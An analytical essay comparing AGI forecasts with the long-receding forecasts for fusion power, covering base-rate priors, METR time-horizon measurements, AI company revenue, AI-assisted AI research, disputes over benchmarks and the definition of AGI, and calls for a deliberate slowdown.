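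The starting year matters more if we discard the early failures. Someone might argue that AI researchers had no real chance before about 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Laplace's rule then gives a 27% chance of AGI in the next ten years. A fusion supporter could likewise start counting in 1969, when British scientists confirmed the Soviet tokamak results, but that raises fusion's chance only to 15%.

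According to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), Laplace illustrated his rule of succession with 1,826,213 days of uninterrupted sunrises, then added that anyone who understood why the sun rises could be far more confident. The rule is for people who know nothing about the mechanism behind what they are predicting, so it doesn't suit fusion physicists, who know a lot about how fusion works.

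It also gives new projects far too high a chance of success, 50% on the first trial. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calculated that someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance within ten years, or 99% if each trial were a month instead of a year. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, proposed a correction that leads to the same formula as Turchi's rule for something that has never happened. For a field that is seventy years old, it gives 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%, for the next ten years, which is almost the same as the uncorrected figure. The correction makes a much larger difference for a young field.

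A comment on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* raises a more serious problem. The rule treats each year as an independent attempt with the same odds, but better technology should make success more likely over time.

### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson's report deals with both problems. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe about its arrival if they know only how much effort has gone into it and that it hasn't arrived yet. He replaces Laplace's 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower one, usually 1 in 300. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (300 + n).

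Seventy years of failure lower that annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The chance over the next ten years is about 2.6%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule. The difference comes almost entirely from the starting assumption that ambitious research takes a long time, rather than from the record of failure. So a sceptic who gives AGI a very low chance can't justify it by the seventy years alone, and needs a reason to have expected centuries of work from the beginning.

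Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. In one version, it is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. This reflects the idea that each advance takes more work than the last. A field whose total effort grows by 4.3% a year, his benchmark for ordinary research, gets about four trials a year. He estimates that the total effort in AI has grown by about 11% a year, which gives it more than ten trials a year. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system, and that amount has grown even faster.

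| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Combining the versions, Davidson arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The computing figure depends on spending forecasts. He gave about equal weight to two possible costs for the largest training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. The lower amount now looks far too low for an industry that Gary Marcus describes as a trillion-dollar bet.

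The same arithmetic gives different forecasts for AI and fusion. If fusion research had continued at a constant level for seventy years, ten more years would increase the total effort by a seventh, or about 13 trials. AI research growing at 11% a year would add about 105 trials in the same period. With Davidson's starting assumptions, the chance of success in the next ten years is about 0.8% for fusion and 5% for AGI, whereas counting in years gave 2.6% for both.

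This comparison is rough. Fusion budgets rose and fell, and private companies have raised more than half of their money since 2023, so trials are now accumulating faster than the example assumes. Davidson's 11% also relies mainly on the growth in published AI papers, many of which have little to do with AGI. Still, the comparison shows how a sceptic and an enthusiast can start from the same seventy-year record and reach very different odds.

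One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's method, called the method useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson anticipated part of this objection. He doesn't think research literally consists of separate attempts, and says we can read the model as a spread of guesses about the total effort required. But the reader is right that someone still has to choose the starting probability, and Davidson admits his choice is highly subjective.

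Davidson also modelled AGI as several independent achievements, all of them required. In this model, the chance of success starts tiny, rises for some decades, then slowly declines. If the chance of AGI in the first hundred years is held fixed, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. These estimates assume only that at least one achievement is still missing.

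Fusion power still needs at least two advances, since nobody has produced net electricity or bred tritium at the rate a plant needs. If each advance had a 12% chance of happening in the next decade, and the two were independent, the chance of getting both would be about 1.4%. Nobody can do the same calculation for AGI with any confidence, because researchers don't agree on what is missing.

### Too hopeful, or never paid for

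Optimism can also make a date recede, but only a particular kind produces the fusion joke, in which the wait never gets shorter. Suppose a plant needs sixty more years of work and researchers always report half of what remains. They now say thirty years, and in thirty years they will say fifteen. The forecast date slips by six months a year, so the wait still gets shorter and the plant is eventually built.

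A forecast stays at "thirty years" only if researchers discover new work as fast as they finish the old. If each year of work reveals nine months of unexpected work, the date slips by nine months a year, the rate given by the straight line that Takeda and colleagues fitted to forecasts for demonstration plants. The leaks in Spitzer's plasmas revealed unexpected work of this kind. Turchi suspects that optimism matters most in a technology's early, exploratory stage, when there are few hard facts to restrain it.

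A forecast date can also recede because a project lacks funding, even if the forecast wasn't optimistic. A project that needs twenty years of full funding and gets none is still twenty years from completion a decade later. If it gets enough money to work at half speed, the date slips by six months a year. American fusion planners defended their 1976 schedule on these grounds, with some justification.

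The table shows what each explanation would imply about a new forecast that fusion is thirty years away, and what kind of evidence would support that explanation.

| Explanation | Meaning of "thirty years away" | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | An even chance within about 20 years, and an average wait of 30 | Among many similar projects, old ones succeed as often each year as new ones |
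| Unknown difficulty | Probably more than thirty years, if the forecaster has ignored the long failure | Old projects succeed less often each year than new ones |
| Optimism | Sixty years, if forecasters usually see half of the work | Projects finish late even with full funding |
| Unmet condition | Thirty years after the money arrives | Funded stages finish on time and unfunded ones never start |

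Fusion's history can't distinguish a constant hazard (the same chance of success each year) from unknown difficulty, because fusion power will arrive only once. Telling them apart would take data on many projects of different ages, and the closest example is mathematics. An AI Impacts study of notable conjectures, cited by Davidson, found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. At that rate, about two-thirds would still be open after seventy years. Comparing conjectures of different ages would show whether the old ones are harder, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building a reactor.

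The fusion record can test the other two explanations, and it supports both. Some machines were never funded, while others were funded but still fell short or ran late. Lack of money therefore only partly explains fusion's delays, and it would be a weaker explanation for AI companies if their dates began to recede.

### Who picked fusion?

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how those turned out. People who choose fusion for this purpose usually already have doubts about AGI. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* offers readers a choice between two technologies, and one of them, fusion, is known for being late. Forecasters can't estimate how often such technologies arrive from a single case that was picked because it hasn't arrived.

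People once made the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, but it eventually arrived. Powered flight took longer: George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aeroplane in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew one in 1903. For most of that time balloons were the only aircraft that worked, but Turchi points out that heavy machines with piston engines eventually overtook them.

Davidson's preferred class is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and fusion clearly belongs in it. He lists 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years, so neither fusion nor AI is unusually late by that standard. But this list has the opposite bias, because it contains only successes. If there were also 11 projects still unfinished after 75 years, only about a quarter of all 22 would have succeeded in that time. Davidson allows for the bias by assuming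 a 25% chance of success within a hundred years, which gives his 1 in 300.

He also considers other assumptions about the same class defensible, and these give a first-year chance between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50. With time measured in calendar years, that range puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 0.5% and 12%. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that the same odds should apply to other technologies in the class, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. This check is useful because a method that gives good odds to every ambitious project will predict more breakthroughs than occur. Davidson had used a similar argument to cap the first-year odds at about 1 in 100.

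A forecast based on past cases has to cover a wide range of dates because so much depends on the choice of reference class. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for such a range instead of committing to an early or a late date. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI, which would at least double the pace of scientific progress, was 2038, but that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. If it hasn't arrived by 2030 and he has learned nothing else, he will have to move his median later, even though he made no mistake in the original forecast.

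## Does AI's visible progress break the comparison?

Steep progress alone does not distinguish AI from fusion, because fusion's triple product also rose steeply before it stalled. Measures of AI progress are rising even faster than the triple product did. Whether they can keep rising depends partly on things fusion lacked after the mid-1990s, such as money for the next machine and a quick way to test new designs.

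### How people measure progress in AI

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

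chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^s).

Here s describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, with length measured by the time a person would need. The chance is one half when the task length equals the horizon, which is why METR calls this the 50% time horizon. When a model with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

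*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score. According to Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI data, the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty using results from models tested on several benchmarks, so it can still rank models that score near the maximum on older tests. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at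 length before answering.

Most of the horizons in this table come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the index scores come from Globaia and Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 122 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
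| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | – | 174 |

By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, every four months between o1 and GPT-5, and every three months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The index rose 24 points in the fifteen months after GPT-5, or about 19 a year, which is also faster than Epoch AI's trend. That rate depends on a single new model, though, and Globaia leaves open whether the latest jump is a one-off.

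AI's progress curve has been getting steeper, while fusion's was already flattening by 1997. But fusion's curve was also getting steeper in 1978, before it flattened.

The recent horizons are also very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR with little evidence of the model's upper limit. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks, so the best-known graph of AI progress is of little use for judging the newest models.

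### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, almost 14 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Getting there takes

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

At four months per doubling, that would take about 15 months, until May 2027. At the older rate of seven months, it would take about 27 months, until the spring of 2028.

The starting point alone could change these dates substantially. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 5 hours, the faster rate gives 20 months instead of 15. If the horizon was 66 hours, that rate gives 5 months, and some model should have passed the mark in July 2026.

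Reliability is a bigger problem. A model that fails half the time is of limited use to an employer who can't easily check the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Applying METR's formula to those two numbers gives about seven minutes at 90% and seven seconds at 99%. METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99% horizon properly, so the last figure is only an extrapolation.

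If the gap between 50% and 80% stayed that wide, a model would reach a working month at 80% reliability 14 months after reaching it at 50% at the fast rate, or 24 months after at the slow one. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so the gap should delay the date once rather than keep pushing it back. But in The Decoder's figures, Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, which is a small reason not to rely on this.

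A month-long horizon would not amount to AGI either. METR compares its tasks to work done by a new hire or a freelancer who knows little about the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. An area where the horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years at the fast rate and almost four at the slow one.

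Nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough, either. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed to automate programming at an AI company from three years to one year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that it is unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. Fusion researchers knew from Lawson's work how large the triple product had to be. The AI trend is faster, but forecasters have to guess what horizon it must reach.

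### Selling what already works

AI developers sell every generation of their systems, including those that fail half the time, whereas a tokamak that falls short of net electricity has no electricity to sell. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

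Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the annualised revenue of one Anthropic product, the programming tool Claude Code, at over $2.5 billion in the spring of 2026. Both companies were private at the time, so such figures depend on what the companies chose to announce and what reporters heard from anonymous sources. Annualised revenue is also a projection of a full year's revenue from a shorter recent period.

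Still, like the chip makers in Brian Potter's comparison, AI companies can use sales from each generation of products to help fund the next. They also depend on investors, but an investor who doubts the predicted date of AGI can still buy shares in a company with fast-growing sales.

A sceptic can reply that sales are weak evidence of how near AGI is. From the 1950s onwards, computer sales kept growing and computers became vastly faster, but the dates in public forecasts of human-level AI moved about a year later each year. Current systems may also be less useful than their scores suggest. Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that the best AI agents score 66% to 93% on four benchmarks of realistic computer work, but that fewer than 10% of companies use agents yet in most business functions.

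Both points are fair, and they limit the conclusion. Revenue doesn't show that AGI is close, but it makes AI research less likely to run out of money, as American tokamak research did, while the date slips.

The protection may not last, though. A product that earned $2.5 billion a year and kept growing eightfold each year would earn $1.3 trillion a year after three years. Growth has to slow long before that, even if the technology keeps improving, and investors could mistake the slowdown for a failure of the technology.

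### A new model every few months

The top place on the Epoch index has changed companies 12 times since March 2023, or about once every four months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* already recommends the newer GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

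Fusion researchers have had to wait far longer to learn from a large machine. TFTR set its record triple product about twelve years after Princeton switched it on. ITER's partners signed their agreement in November 2006, and its team expects to start experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. In this respect AI looks more like electric rocket propulsion, Peter Turchi's example of a technology that benefited from quick rounds of testing.

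NIF complicates this argument. Its operators can fire the laser up to three times a day, yet they needed more than twelve years to reach breakeven. They could change the fuel pellets and the timing of the laser pulses, but they could not build a larger laser whenever results fell short. AI developers have more freedom, since they can redesign and retrain the whole model. But they also depend on new data centres, which take years to plan and build.

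Testing will also become slower as the tasks get longer. METR needs one to two weeks to evaluate a model on its current tasks. Timing just one person on each of 100 month-long tasks would take more than eight person-years of paid work. Developers could rely on expert guesses of task length, as METR already does for some tasks, but this would make the measurements less trustworthy when forecasters most needed them.

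### The money fusion never had

The LessWrong post that compared AGI with fusion assumed that fusion had far more money than AI, and that the largest AI projects cost tens of millions of dollars. Globaia now describes hundreds of billions of dollars flowing into AI infrastructure, about ten thousand times as much. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is for single projects and the second for a whole industry, and much of the new equipment will serve customers instead of training models. Even so, AI now has far more money than fusion, whose private companies had raised about $13 billion in their entire history by June 2026.

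If the predicted date of AGI starts to recede while spending stays at its current level, AI companies won't be able to blame a lack of money the way fusion researchers did.

The money could still run out at a later step, as it did when the United States cancelled TFTR's proposed successors. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the recent acceleration, cites research by Parker Whitfill and colleagues finding that computing power and time horizons have both grown three- to fourfold a year. If progress kept requiring computing power to grow that fast, five more years would take between 240 and 1,000 times as much. Cheaper chips would provide part of the increase, but the rest would require more spending, and an industry that already spends hundreds of billions cannot multiply its budget many times over.

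Toby Ord has a more specific reason to expect slower progress. According to the same post, he argues that recent gains have come mainly from inference scaling, which means using more computing power each time a model works on a problem. Developers could increase this quickly from a low starting level, but each further increase makes every answer more expensive. If he is right, progress should soon slow to its pre-2024 pace.

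*METR Time Horizons* considers such a slowdown, in which the horizon doubles every three and a half months for two years and then goes back to doubling every seven. The horizon would still be about ten times longer than if it had doubled every seven months throughout, which puts AI two years ahead of the old schedule. A return to the slower rate would therefore delay a month-long horizon only until about 2028.

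Fusion's record triple product stopped rising once governments stopped building larger tokamaks. For AI to stall in the same way, companies would probably have to stop building larger data centres and run out of better methods. METR found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress at Anthropic within twelve months, though it changed its mind several times while studying the question. But twelve months is a short time, and a similar review of fusion at Princeton in the spring of 1994 could have reached the same conclusion, since TFTR's record was less than a year away.

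### When AI helps to build AI

Physicists learned something from each tokamak about how to design the next, but they had to do the research themselves. AI models, by contrast, already write much of the software that goes into their successors. If this speeds up research, AI could have a source of progress that fusion never had.

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic says that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It also divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had its model Claude rate how much of each kind Claude did. Globaia reports that the share Claude "leads", with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. No part of the work was fully automated. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

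An eightfold increase in code produces a smaller increase in research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that it implies at least a doubling in what each researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before METR examined Anthropic's data, estimates that engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI but that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better methods account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

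METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising by about 15 points a year and are now rising by about 29. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

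There are good reasons to be careful with this result:

- It covers one company. When METR added models from other companies, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Globaia explains that this could be nearer the truth if Anthropic was merely catching up in 2025, or too low if its rivals' earlier models were better tuned to the benchmarks.
- The comparison period may have been unusually slow, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.
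- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

Helion's secrecy about its system for recovering electricity causes a similar problem, but an outside group, METR, did see much of Anthropic's data. METR also has some independence. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models, and in May METR (2026) had dismissed an Anthropic staff survey as little evidence about the overall risk. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated rather than exaggerated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,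 research group says*.

The staff's estimates deserve less weight. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and a twelvefold gain for everyone would be hard to reconcile with a company that is progressing only twice as fast.

AI's help also doesn't account for every recent jump in ability. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the leap with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible, who confirmed that they had made the key advances without significant help from AI. METR likewise thinks that other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

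### A jump or a loop?

A faster pace of research could be a one-time jump, or it could be the start of a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose research doubles its pace, so that what used to be a year's worth of progress takes six months. If AI's help only keeps up with the growing difficulty of the research, each later year's worth would also take six months. But if each year's worth makes research 50% faster, the next would take four months, the one after that less than three, and the whole series, including the first six months, would fit into eighteen months however long it ran. In practice, some limit such as the supply of chips would end the speedup, but a great deal could happen first.

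METR's data are not yet enough to distinguish these cases. Globaia cites three writers at the website Scheme who point out that a one-time jump fits the data as well as a loop does. If the jump came from one larger training run and AI's real contribution is a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against a larger training run as the cause, but outsiders can't check the data behind it.

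Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the loop seriously. They convert METR's estimate into a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.7 times (roughly 2^0.8). That speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which some of them wrote the year before. All six authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

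Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their models had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Fusion forecasters have rarely had to explain progress that was faster than they predicted. But the surprise also means that the model was wrong, and its authors could not settle on why. Their other methods give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Several of these methods extend curves based on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those figures would affect them together, and their results are not independent confirmation.

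Thezvi, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

### What the tests leave out

Gary Marcus accepts that METR built its tasks with care, but in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) he objects to arranging them by how long they take people. One task, writing software to match payments across time zones and currencies, took experts almost 24 hours. A model that succeeds at it cannot necessarily do other things that take a person a day, or even a minute. He mocked a prediction that AI would soon do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks of more than an hour, at a time when models still had trouble picking out the letters in "strawberry".

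Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. A computer can score every task, which leaves out work that requires judgement about what a good result would be. No task involves other people or rival agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the model to ration a scarce resource. The graph's vertical axis depends on how long humans took to do the tasks, and Witkin considers the group who supplied those times too small and too close to METR's circle.

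METR concedes much of this. It found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In January METR (2026) also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. The January changes mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error, so they don't overturn the trend, but they do show how much a model's estimated horizon depends on the choice of tasks.

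The trend has continued since Marcus wrote. The best model in METR's 2025 paper had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and less than a year later the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than six times as long. This is evidence against the prediction that language models would stop improving at programming. It doesn't resolve an objection about what the tests measure, because a model could keep improving on them without acquiring the abilities they don't measure.

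Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in judging which goals to pursue. That judgment may be what AI still lacks. Researchers at a leading company therefore still decide what to work on, and the acceleration METR reports is on well-specified tasks, where someone has already made that decision.

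Fusion has a close parallel, because physicists could raise the triple product for decades without getting any closer to breeding tritium or building walls that last. If choosing good research goals is AI's equivalent of breeding tritium, the time horizon could grow past a month, then a year, before anyone knew how far away AGI was.

One weakness of the parallel is that AI developers can already test a model's judgement by giving it vaguer instructions, whereas fusion engineers still have no machine in which to test a full breeding blanket. Anthropic reports that in engineering, Claude already works out how to solve a problem when people supply only the goal. This gives sceptics fewer shortcomings to cite than they had a few years ago, although Anthropic is assessing its own product.

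Sceptics can also point out that enthusiasts read too much into the measurements. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's original study did not support claims of AGI within five years and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts. That reading was reasonable with a doubling time of seven months, but it is harder to defend with one of four months.

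### Did AGI arrive in September?

OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra made the uncertainty about definitions a practical problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzle test, got the 99.9% with a set-up that used features designed by OpenAI. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up for comparing models.

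Some people took the launch as the arrival of AGI. Marcus disagreed, and ARC Prize said it was not making that claim. A model had scored almost perfectly on a test with "AGI" in its name, but this did not settle the argument because nobody had agreed beforehand that such a score would count.

By contrast, critics of NIF's December 2022 laser shot questioned its importance for energy, but few disputed that it had passed breakeven. Private companies can blur the meaning of net electricity, as Helion has done, but an electricity customer will know whether a fusion plant is supplying power. AGI could conceivably arrive by one serious definition while forecasters using another keep moving their date later.

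That makes it harder to say whether AI's progress has broken the comparison. A forecaster who meant a system that beats people at difficult mathematics problems can claim success, while one who meant a system that could run a research laboratory without help is still waiting. METR's report favors the second forecaster, because it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

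### Slowing down on purpose

AGI could also arrive late because people decide to delay it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed.

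Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that no substantial deliberate slowdown will happen, but they argue for one. They think companies are not on track to keep a superhuman AI researcher aligned with human intentions, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, has also called for a pause until safety and security are much better.

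Their dates are therefore conditional, like those in the American fusion plan of 1976. The fusion dates depended on funding, whereas these depend on companies and governments not stepping in to slow development, even though the forecasters hope they will. If a pause begins in 2027 and the year ends without a superhuman AI researcher, we will learn very little from the missed date about whether the forecast was too optimistic. Sceptics could reasonably ask for proof that the pause caused the delay, since fusion researchers spent decades blaming missed dates on funding they never received. The evidence would be easier to find in AI, because developers could show how fast their models were improving when they stopped.
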